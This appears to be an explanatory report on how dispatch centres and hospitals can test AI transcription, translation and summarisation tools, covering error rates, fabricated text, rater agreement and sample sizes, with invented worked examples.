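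Accuracy held up until the noise was almost as loud as the speech, then fell sharply. The word error rate was 6 percentage points higher than in the quietest condition when the speech was about 3 decibels louder than the noise, and 20 points higher when the noise was 2 decibels louder than the speech. Noise from crowded indoor spaces such as stations caused the most errors, such as "intranasal" for "intravenous", while background chatter made little difference. A score for similarity of meaning barely changed even in the worst noise, so a vendor who reported only that score could make a badly degraded transcript look fine.

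RescueSpeech was by far the worst of the six, although it is a version of Whisper trained further on German rescue dialogues. Moser and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of extra training material, about 1.6 hours. Their test material was also limited, because it used synthetic voices, which don't cry, slur or hesitate.

Real emergency radio is harder to transcribe. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared three speech-recognition models with human transcripts of 25,893 Baltimore police transmissions and found average word error rates of 48%, 60% and 68%. The errors also followed a pattern. Whisper often missed "10", "4" and "9", which are parts of the numeric codes that officers use, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. Further training on police radio left similar gaps. A keyword alert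 that relied on these transcripts would often miss important police terms.

Having people transcribe a small sample of calls can correct such errors in statistics, though not in the individual transcripts a dispatcher would use. Suppose a centre wants to know how often callers mention a gun. The program finds 360 mentions in 10,000 calls, or 0.036 per call. People transcribe another 500 calls and find 25 mentions (0.050 per call), while the program finds 15 (0.030). The program therefore misses 0.020 mentions per call, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 calls is 0.056. In the Baltimore data, Molloy and colleagues got statistically valid estimates for 56% of police keywords with this method, compared with 43% from the program alone and 27% from the human sample alone.

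*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) simulated damaged public-safety radio signals and found that human listeners outperformed every speech-recognition setup tested. The gap was widest when the signal lost data in long bursts. A careful listener is therefore a reasonable source of reference transcripts even for poor audio, but should be free to mark words as inaudible.

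Accents and dialects can affect accuracy more than noise does. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, cites earlier work in which Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. Further training reduced the rate to 30%, but it is typically below 5% for standard English. The proposal adds that callers may move further towards dialect under stress, so a test on calm speakers could understate the error rate.

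Other evidence suggests that results on calm speech are a poor guide to results on real calls. *TRIDENT* cites a program for recognising emotion in speech whose accuracy fell from 63% in the laboratory to 46% on emergency calls. Recognising emotion is a different task from transcription, but both involve the same voices and phone lines.

Whispered speech is worth testing separately because a caller hiding from an intruder may whisper. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, one dictation setup had a word error rate of 61% on whispered speech, and nearly all the errors were missing words. Another setup missed only 2% of whispered words.

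Telephone lines also cause transcription errors. A traditional line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the sound of an "s" lies, so it removes part of the difference between *sesenta* and *setenta*. Overlapping speech adds more errors. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), which covers programmes from prepared sermons to phone-ins, reports a pattern consistent with clear, planned speech being easier to transcribe than overlapping or telephone-quality speech. It also uses simple software checks to flag audio with little speech, high background noise or distortion, all of which indicate a higher risk of error. A dispatch centre could use similar flags during a call to decide whether the transcript needs a closer check.

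The table below shows how much results depend on the material. The studies used different programs and scoring rules, so comparisons between rows are only rough.

| Speech | Programs tested | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet English dictation | Best of nine setups | 5.5% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |
| Emergency medical conversations | Best of four models, on ten samples | 31% | *EgoEMS* |
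| Baltimore police radio | Three models | 48% to 68% | Molloy and colleagues |
| Jamaican Patois | Whisper, before and after further training | 89% and 30% | *TRIDENT* |

*EgoEMS* (2025), which presents a set of recordings from emergency medical work, describes the 31% result as showing high reliability. That may be fair for a first draft that people will correct, but about one error for every three words matters much more to an operator who acts on the text as it stands.

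### Text where nobody spoke

A speech-recognition program can also produce a fluent sentence from silence or background noise. If a recording contains no speech, any text in its transcript is fabricated, but word error rate can't measure this because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented passages tended to change from run to run, they transcribed each recording twice and looked for differing passages that made the transcripts longer than the true text. They then reviewed these cases by hand.

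Whisper fabricated text for 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts with fabrications, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, an invented name or a false statement about someone's health. When one speaker mentioned that a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming, Whisper added "at least one worker who sustained critical shock". In a dispatch centre, an invented casualty could lead staff to send a crew to the wrong call first.

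Fabrications were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of pauses, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, against 15% for the others. Emergency calls also have pauses, such as when a caller puts the phone down to start CPR or goes to look for a house number.

The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the method missed any fabrication that came out the same both times. Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced fabrications. The researchers found no fabrications when they ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' products, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, that comparison favoured the competitors, because Whisper had already failed on these recordings. A fair comparison would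 have used a fresh random sample for every product.

Later tests on recordings with no speech show that the problem persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) as finding that a newer version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87% for the same version on their own test set and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals. The gap between the 40% and 87% rates shows how much the choice of sounds matters. Neither rate predicts how often a normal call will contain a fabrication, because most of a call is speech.

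Other companies' models also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested four of them, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and found that they wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, but that is the developers' result on a test set they assembled themselves.

A tool that transcribes speech accurately can still produce text when no one is speaking. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, OpenAI's Whisper-1 had the lowest word error rates for both quiet and whispered English but wrote text for every clip without speech. A test set should therefore include silent lines, hold music, sirens and barking dogs.

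### Translations that the operator cannot read

An operator who doubts an English transcript can replay the recording, but this doesn't help with a translation from Vietnamese unless the operator knows Vietnamese. The operator can notice an odd sentence in the translation, but has no reason to suspect a fluent one that gives the wrong dose. Most of the evidence about a translation tool's accuracy therefore has to come from testing by bilingual people before the tool goes into use.

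Hospitals still have strong reasons to use machine translation. Patients leaving an emergency department need their discharge instructions when they leave. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* notes that professional written translation commonly takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes even in exceptional cases.

Most tests of translation accuracy in emergency care have used discharge instructions. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study in which Khoong and colleagues translated discharge instructions with Google Translate. Most sentences were accurate, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese carried a risk of clinically significant harm.

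These rates are per sentence, but a patient receives the whole document. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence set of instructions would have a 33% chance of containing at least one potentially harmful error in Spanish and an 81% chance in Chinese. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true chances are probably lower. Even so, a tester should report the rate per document as well as per sentence.

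In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) extended the testing to seven languages, including Tagalog, Armenian and Farsi. Native speakers rated translations of 20 common phrases for fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of any error. Separate ratings are useful because a translation's fluency does not show whether it is safe.

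Language models have since replaced the systems in those studies, and at least some results are encouraging. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of discharge instructions into Spanish. Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. But Spanish is one of the languages with the most training text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model translates into Armenian. The sample is also too small to rule out rare errors, since even a perfect score on 100 documents would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

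The difficulty of the text also matters. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to write instructions in their own words and compared translations across levels of complexity. A test that uses only standard phrases may miss the abbreviations and long sentences that busy staff write.

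### Back-translation and quality estimates

Someone who can't read a translation can still get some evidence of its accuracy. One method is back-translation, in which a program translates the text into the other language and then back into English. The writer compares the two English versions. If "take two tablets" comes back as "take twelve tablets", at least one of the translations is wrong.

The comparison involves two translations, but the author sees only the combined result. The second translation may introduce a new error, leading the author to reject a good first translation. More seriously, it may undo an error in the first, so that the author doesn't notice it.

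In an invented example, a nurse writes "Take one tablet once a day". A translation program produces *Tome una tableta once al día*, leaving the English word "once" untranslated. In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so a patient would read this as an instruction to take a tablet eleven times a day. When the program translates the sentence back into English, it may keep "once", because "once a day" is far more common than "eleven a day". The nurse then sees an exact copy of the original sentence and gives the patient the instructions.

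The other method is quality estimation, in which a model compares the translation with the original and scores how well it preserves the meaning, without needing a human translation. The score is quick to read but does not show what might be wrong, and developers usually train these models to rate overall quality rather than danger to a patient.

Mehandru and colleagues compared back-translation with quality estimation in a randomised experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first did this without help. Then 35 of them repeated the task with back-translations and 30 with quality estimates, which sorted the translations into three levels. Three bilingual physicians had already rated each translation for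 accuracy and clinical risk.

The researchers scored each decision by the physician's confidence, adding points for a correct decision and subtracting them for a wrong one. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100. The average score in the quality-estimate group rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with it. Back-translation made no significant difference (7.9 without and 8.6 with). Even 19.6 is a poor score, since a fully confident physician who was right 60% of the time would score 20.

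The ranking reversed for the most dangerous errors. Of the physicians with back-translations, 94% correctly withheld a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those with quality estimates. For a life-threatening error about epilepsy medicine, the figures were 97% and 80%. The quality estimates were poor for such sentences. Of the nine translations that the bilingual physicians rated as moderately risky or worse, the model gave two its highest rating and only two its lowest.

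Part of the advantage of back-translation may come from making people more suspicious in general. The back-translation group was better than the quality-estimate group at rejecting bad translations but worse at accepting good ones. A hospital with a translator on call could tolerate extra rejections, since the translator would review more sentences. But if rejecting a translation means sending the patient home with nothing in their language, needless rejections also do harm.

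The detection rates come from one language, a 2023 system and a small set of sentences that the researchers deliberately filled with likely errors, so another hospital shouldn't use them directly in its own calculations. The experiment supports using the methods together, with quality estimates to find doubtful sentences and back-translations to look for dangerous ones. Neither method replaces a qualified translator's review of critical text, which some healthcare rules require.

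### Live calls and weather warnings

Back-translation is less useful to a dispatcher than to the physician in the experiment, who wrote the English original and could compare it with the English that came back. The dispatcher receives an English translation of Spanish speech, so a back-translation would be in Spanish, which the dispatcher can't read. Only the caller could judge it, for instance if the system spoke the address back to them.

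Translating a live call also requires speech recognition, which a study of written discharge instructions does not test. If a program transcribes 95% of addresses correctly and the translation preserves 98% of those, only about 93% will reach the dispatcher intact. To find the cause of an error, a tester can run the translation program on a correct human transcript. If the English is then right, the speech recognition caused the error.

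Real calls raise other problems that a written test can't show. Callers switch between languages, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that even the system most accurate on languages other than English lost one of the languages in 11% of two-language recordings. More accurate systems can also be slower. The typical wait was 1.85 seconds for Whisper-1, which starts only after the speaker has finished, and 0.36 seconds for one of the faster setups. A tester should measure delay as well as errors, since a pause after every sentence may lead the caller and dispatcher to talk over each other.

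The official accounts are little help with any of this. NTIA reports that the centre in New Orleans began with calls about car accidents and at first translated in only one direction, with plans for two. It adds that AI can help staff understand callers whose speech is unclear. A centre considering such a tool would need to ask for error rates by language or measure them itself.

Automated translations of public weather warnings, which the US National Weather Service has used, need a different test. A dispatcher can ask a caller to repeat something, but thousands of people may act on a mistranslated tornado warning without asking anyone. In US usage, a "watch" means that dangerous weather is possible, and a "warning" means that it is happening or about to happen. A translation that doesn't distinguish between the two may leave people at home when they should be in a shelter.

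However, warnings are easier to test thoroughly than calls because forecasters reuse much of the wording. Bilingual forecasters can approve the standard phrases in advance, so the software only has to fill in places, times and wind speeds. Testers can then concentrate on those details and any free text. They can also ask native speakers from different countries what they would do after reading the message.

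### A test protocol

The centre should take a random sample of recorded calls from several weeks, including nights, weekends and at least one busy period. This sample will contain few calls in less common languages, so the centre should add more of them. It should also add recordings without speech. A vendor should never choose the sample or see it in advance.

The number of recordings needed for a test depends on the error rate that the centre needs to detect. If a test of n recordings finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so even after 30 calls without an error, the program could be making errors in one call out of ten. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* used six transcripts to measure accuracy, which is enough to reveal a program that fails constantly but not one that fails once in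 twenty calls.

Two people should independently produce a reference transcript or translation from the audio, without seeing the AI output, and a third should settle their differences. Correcting an AI draft is faster, but people tend to miss plausible errors. The centre should decide in advance what counts as an error. The study of transfer calls ignored slight misspellings of surnames, which may be reasonable for a summary of a heart attack but not for a search of police records.

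Full transcripts are expensive, and many of the recordings don't need them. To score addresses, a listener only has to find the address in the recording and write it down. The centre can therefore fully transcribe a small part of the sample and score critical items, such as addresses, on a much larger part.

**Rating the translations.** Each translation needs at least two bilingual raters who know the caller's dialect and the work. They should check it against the recording, not the AI transcript, and rate its accuracy separately from the harm an error could do. Mixing in some professional translations, without telling the raters which they are, shows how the tool compares with the service it might replace.

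The tester should use the same settings and audio quality as in live work, and run at least some recordings twice, since fabrications may change from one run to the next. The tester should also record the date and the tool's version. Moser and colleagues could not give a fixed version for the commercial program that performed best in their study, because its developer changes it continuously.

**Reporting the results.** The report should give a rate for each critical item in each group, with a range that reflects the size of the sample. The example below uses invented results for addresses, with 95% confidence intervals as the ranges.

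| Group | Share of all calls | Recordings tested | Wrong or missing addresses | Error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, clear line | 70% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| English, noisy line | 20% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Translated from Spanish | 10% | 300 | 18 | 6% | 3.8% to 9.3% |

The tester found 29 errors in 1,000 recordings, a rate of 2.9%. The sample contains a far larger share of noisy and translated calls than the centre normally receives, so the overall error rate is calculated by weighting each group by its share of the centre's calls, which gives 1.55%.

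In the earlier address example, a read-back that caught 80% of errors was worth doing if the error rate exceeded about 1%. The ranges for noisy calls and translated calls both lie entirely above that figure, so the centre should keep the read-back for both. For clear calls in English, the range runs from well below 1% to well above it, so the test does not show whether the read-back is worth doing. If the centre checked the addresses in 2,000 such calls and found 10 errors, the rate would still be 0.5%, but the top of the range would fall to 0.9%. That result would support dropping the read-back on those calls, but only if the estimates of delay and detection were also sound.

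## Testing summaries for invented and missing facts

An accurate transcript can still lead to a dangerous summary, because summarising leaves out some information and rewords the rest. Testers can't score summaries like transcripts, since two good summaries of the same call may have few words in common. A useful test therefore compares facts instead of words. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Its score would barely drop if a summary left out the "no" before "chest pain", and *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* found that ROUGE may be unreliable for clinical summaries.

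### Scoring a summary claim by claim

First, two people who do the operator's job each listen to the recording or read the record and list the facts an operator would need from it. They settle their differences before either sees a summary, because someone who reads a fluent summary first may accept its choice of facts and forget to list what it leaves out. They include a fact only if its absence could change what the operator does, which keeps the list short enough to use.

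A rater then splits the summary into single claims. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rating whole sentences in AI-written accounts of hospital stays. Clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time on single claims and 84.7% on sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly right.

The rater compares each claim in the summary with the source and marks it as supported, contradicted (a distortion) or absent from the source (a fabrication). The rater then checks the summary against the list of needed facts and marks each missing fact as an omission. Finally, the rater grades each error by the harm it could do.

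In an invented example, a father rings a nurse advice line about his four-year-old daughter. She has had a fever for two days and has a rash that does not fade when he presses a glass against it. He gave her paracetamol at 6 pm and again at 8 pm. She is alert, and she is allergic to penicillin. The AI summary reads: "Girl, 4, fever for two days, with rash. Father gave paracetamol at 6 pm. She has been drowsy. A GP saw her this morning."

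| Starting point | Fact | Mark | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Girl aged four | Supported | None |
| Summary | Fever for two days | Supported | None |
| Summary | Has a rash | Supported | None |
| Summary | Paracetamol at 6 pm | Supported | None |
| Summary | Has been drowsy | Contradicted | Minor: an unnecessary urgent visit |
| Summary | A GP saw her this morning | Absent | Serious: the nurse may assume a doctor has examined the rash |
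| List of needed facts | Rash does not fade when pressed | Omitted | Severe: a delay in treating possible meningitis |
| List of needed facts | Second dose at 8 pm | Omitted | Moderate: another dose too soon |
| List of needed facts | Allergic to penicillin | Omitted | Severe: a crew may give her penicillin |

The two worst errors are both omissions. The girl does have a rash, so a rater who only compared the summary's claims with the recording would mark that claim as supported and move on. The list of needed facts also includes the father's statement that she was alert, but the rater has already counted that error as a distortion and should not count it again as an omission.

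Some claims are hard to mark. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist asked a simulated patient about hearing voices, and the AI note recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist thought this was a good translation into clinical language, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that such wording may imply a more specific assessment than took place. Raters need a written rule for these cases, and a stricter one for negatives than for other paraphrases. If nobody asked about allergies, "no allergies" is a fabrication, while "allergies not discussed" is accurate and lets the reader know to ask.

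Raters also have to compare the summary with everything the operator would otherwise have consulted, not just the text the tool received. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a tool that summarised patients' earlier notes. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined, so it sometimes covered only a few of the notes. A tester who compared such a summary with only those notes might find nothing missing.

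### Grading harm

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is close to the definition of the errors that make up p. They then combined how often the error occurred with how severe the harm could be, from a minor upset to the deaths of several patients. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted a related engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by severity and likelihood.

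Asgari and colleagues put errors that occur in fewer than 1% of cases in their lowest likelihood category. An error in one of every 200 notes would fall in that category, but a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day would see it five times a day. Reporting the rate itself next to the severity is safer, because readers can then multiply the rate by the number of summaries they expect.

### How far raters agree

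Two raters can agree on almost every claim and still disagree about most of the errors. Suppose that each of them flags 50 of 1,000 claims as wrong, but only 20 of those flags are on the same claims. They agree on 94% of the claims, mainly because both accepted most of them. If each had flagged 5% of the claims at random, they would have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

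kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the *VeriFact* study, three clinicians judged every claim. Their agreement fell from 88.5% to 34% for claims in AI-written summaries that at least one of them marked as not supported. Some fall was inevitable because this selects the disputed claims. However, when three raters split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so the 34% figure suggests that all three rarely identified the same error. Judgements about safety seem to be difficult in general. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, which studied health advice in Nigeria rather than summaries, found that raters agreed less about safety than about other qualities, with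 a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50.

A tester should therefore not discard an error because only one rater found it. A third person can review every claim that either rater flagged, which is 80 claims in the example. If all 80 are real errors, the overlap between the raters can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The second rater found 20 of the first rater's 50 errors, or 40%. If the second rater found 40% of all errors, the 50 they found would be 40% of 125, so both raters missed 45. The true total is probably higher, since errors that are hard for one person to notice tend to be hard for another.

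This work is slow. For *VeriFact*, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. That is about 2.4 minutes per label. At that speed, one clinician would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 claims. Checking against a short phone call would be much faster than searching a hospital record, but the time needed explains why many testers ask for an overall rating instead.

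### What overall quality scores hide

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco reviewed AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the AI summaries scored 3.67 for overall quality and the physicians' scored 3.77, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewers had no clear preference, but the AI summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians'.

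The reviewers found the AI summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, so good writing may have made up for missing content in the overall score. On average, an error in an AI summary had about the same potential for harm as one in a physician summary. But the AI summaries had more errors, so their average score for overall potential harm was higher, at 0.84 against 0.36, though both are low on a scale from 0 to 7. One of the 100 AI summaries and none of the 100 physician summaries scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. That difference is too small to show which is safer.

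A good average score can also hide some bad summaries. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an early study from 2024, compared AI-generated and physician-written notes for handing patients over from the emergency department to another team. Mean completeness scores were close, at 4.00 out of 5 for the AI notes and 4.16 for the physicians' notes. However, 8% of the ratings of AI notes were 2 out of 5, four times the share for physicians' notes.

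Overall ratings can also mislead in the other direction. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, tested summaries of 70 simulated primary care records. Clinicians gave the AI summaries 7.00 out of 10 and the human ones 7.39, although they judged the AI summaries less likely to omit important information. Raters agreed that 92% of the human summaries contained nothing superfluous, compared with 40% of the AI ones. They also guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a person or an AI had written a summary, so their opinions about AI may have influenced scores that were supposed to be blind.

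More detailed rating instruments solve part of the problem. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, which clinicians use to rate nine qualities of a summary, including accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and organisation. A physician takes 10 or 11 minutes to read the notes and the summary and complete the ratings. The separate scores show which quality is weak, but averaging them can hide it. If all nine used a five-point scale, a summary that scored 1 for thoroughness and 5 for everything else would average 4.6.

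Seven physicians made 779 evaluations with the instrument, and the intraclass correlation was 0.867. This statistic measures the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries, up to a maximum of 1. The figure is higher than it would be for a single rater because it describes the average of several. If it averaged five, the reliability of one would be about 0.57. In addition, half of the 200 summaries came from weaker models that the researchers had instructed to make mistakes, and raters can distinguish good summaries from deliberately bad ones more easily than from slightly flawed ones.

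Even so, the instrument's thoroughness scores were lower for summaries of longer notes, and raters differed more about them. Test samples should therefore include long records, where a summary is most useful and most likely to leave something out.

### From sentence rates to whole documents

Asgari and colleagues carried out what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes at the time. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows for GPT-4, each on 25 primary care consultations, and produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops such tools, and the model dates from 2023, so the error rates are more useful as an example of the calculation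 than as a prediction of how a current tool will perform.

The researchers classed 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) as containing hallucinations. Of these, 82 were fabrications and 56 reversed a fact, for example by saying that a patient did not have a symptom they did have. The rest mixed up topics or stated a cause that nobody had given. The 1.47% therefore includes both fabrications and errors that this report classes as distortions.

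As with translated discharge instructions, the rate for a whole note is higher than the rate per sentence. If r is the rate per sentence and errors are independent, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At a rate r of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one such error. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the chance to 35%. If we count only the 84 major errors, a 20-sentence note has a 12% chance of containing at least one.

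Errors tend to cluster, which lowers the chance that a note contains any. If errors always came in threes, the average would still be 0.29 per 20-sentence note, but only about 10% of notes would have an error. A tester who has scored whole notes can count how many contain an error, without assuming how errors are distributed.

The published omission rate is harder to interpret. The doctors found 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, but most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note. The average transcript had 110 sentences, and the note omitted needed information from 3.8 of them. If, hypothetically, only 20 of the 110 contained anything the note needed, the tool left out 19% of what mattered. A list of needed facts is therefore a better basis for an omission rate than the length of the transcript.

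There were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in the study by Asgari and colleagues. Omissions were much more common overall, but 17% of them were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues emphasise the percentages and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but the totals are more relevant to an organisation deciding how to check notes.

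Other studies mostly agree that omissions are the larger problem. Kahl and colleagues found 46 complaints of missing information but only 5 of false information in physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. One of the five was dangerous because the summary called a narrowed heart valve "moderate" when a cardiologist had described it as "severe". The reported kappa of 0.64 measures how well two people agreed when sorting the comments, not whether the physicians had found all the errors. Some comments criticised summaries that the same physicians had marked as positive on the vendor's form.

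The tool in that study used the March 2023 release of GPT-4, whose small capacity caused some of the omissions. Shemtob and colleagues' result with simulated records is an exception, but their summaries also contained the extra padding. A tool can reduce omissions by writing longer summaries, so a test should report summary length along with the number of omissions.

### How much the instructions matter

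The 18 experiments also show that a single error rate can hide large differences between versions of the same tool. In one version, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This version produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total across all the experiments. A version that used a structured prompt to write the note directly from the transcript produced nine.

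Better instructions, by contrast, reduced omissions. In the versions that filled in a fixed structure, the researchers added rules such as including all important negatives and keeping any quantities mentioned. Over successive attempts, major omissions fell from 61 to none, and minor ones from 130 to 54.

These gains may be smaller on new material because the researchers reused the same 25 consultations while improving the prompt, and so may have fitted it to those cases. A centre should set some recordings aside and test the prompt on them only once, after finalising it. It should also repeat the test when the vendor changes the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

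Summaries written by people are also worth scoring in the same way. When Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from the transcripts, their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. Without that comparison, a centre might reject a tool for errors its staff already make, or accept one that leaves out facts its staff would have recorded.

Published rates from other organisations are a poor substitute for such a test. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this variation probably comes from different definitions and units, because a rate per sentence is usually lower than a rate per document. Only two of the 30 studies tested a tool on data from another institution, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

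### When a test finds no severe errors

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a small pilot study in which physicians at a Stanford hospital unit received AI-drafted discharge summaries for ten weeks and could use, edit or ignore them. The tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and included a hallucination check. Across 384 discharges, the physicians used some of its text in 57% of their final notes. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, rating 88% as having no potential for harm, 1% as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death.

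As in a test of transcripts, finding no errors in n summaries means only that the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n when p is small. With 100 summaries, the limit is about 3%. At that rate, about 11 of the 384 discharges would have had a summary with a severe error.

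To rule out a severe-error rate above 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 summaries without a severe error. Few organisations can score that many claim by claim, but, as with transcripts, they can limit the check to critical items for most of the sample.

The rule also assumes that the 100 summaries are a fair sample and that reviewers would have recognised a severe error. Neither is certain at Stanford. Physicians chose when to give feedback, and they may have done so more often when they found a problem or had time to read carefully. Some also relied on the summary to learn about the patient. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that April Liang, a physician and an author of the study, found the tool especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. A physician in that position can't easily notice that a fact is missing.

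The only rating of moderate harm was for an omission. The summary said that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the treatment was complete and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk, which is another example of how much harm ratings vary.

Physicians reported omissions in 25% of the 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. Many of the missing facts came from events after the tool wrote its overnight draft, or from laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. In other cases, the model had not treated a detail as important. A tester should record these causes separately. A later draft would fix the first and access to more data would fix the second, but only the third requires a better summariser or better instructions.

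### Automated evaluators

Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The simplest approach uses an entailment model, which labels a claim as supported if a passage implies it, contradicted if the passage conflicts with it, and absent if the passage does neither. This works best on short passages, because in a long hospital record the evidence for one claim may be spread over several notes.

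*VeriFact* uses a language model to split a summary into claims and the patient's record into facts. For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, and the language model decides whether they support it. In one summary, the system rejected a claim that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that doctors had inserted the tube for procedures. A hurried reader could easily miss this error because the patient had both septic shock and a breathing tube.

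For AI-written summaries, *VeriFact*'s best results matched the clinicians' settled verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system outperforms the average clinician, since the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. But agreement between clinicians can understate their individual accuracy, because either one can be wrong. Two clinicians who each matched the settled verdict on 94% of claims, and made independent errors, would agree with each other on only about 89%. An individual clinician may well be more accurate than the software on single claims.

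High overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well an automated evaluator detects errors, because most claims are true and it could score well by approving them all. A buyer should ask what share of unsupported claims the evaluator flags, and how many correct claims it flags by mistake.

Automated claim splitting can create errors as well. From a summary that listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, the model produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't show. *VeriFact* also treats the patient's record as true, so it will approve a summary that repeats an old mistake in the notes.

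A language model can also act as a judge and fill in a rating instrument. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini used PDSQI-9 and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human raters, taking 22 seconds per evaluation. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, which reports on the same research, adds that combining several AI judges did not improve on the best single one. This level of agreement is good enough to compare two versions of a prompt or to choose which summaries a clinician should read, but it doesn't show that the judge would detect one missing allergy in an otherwise excellent summary.

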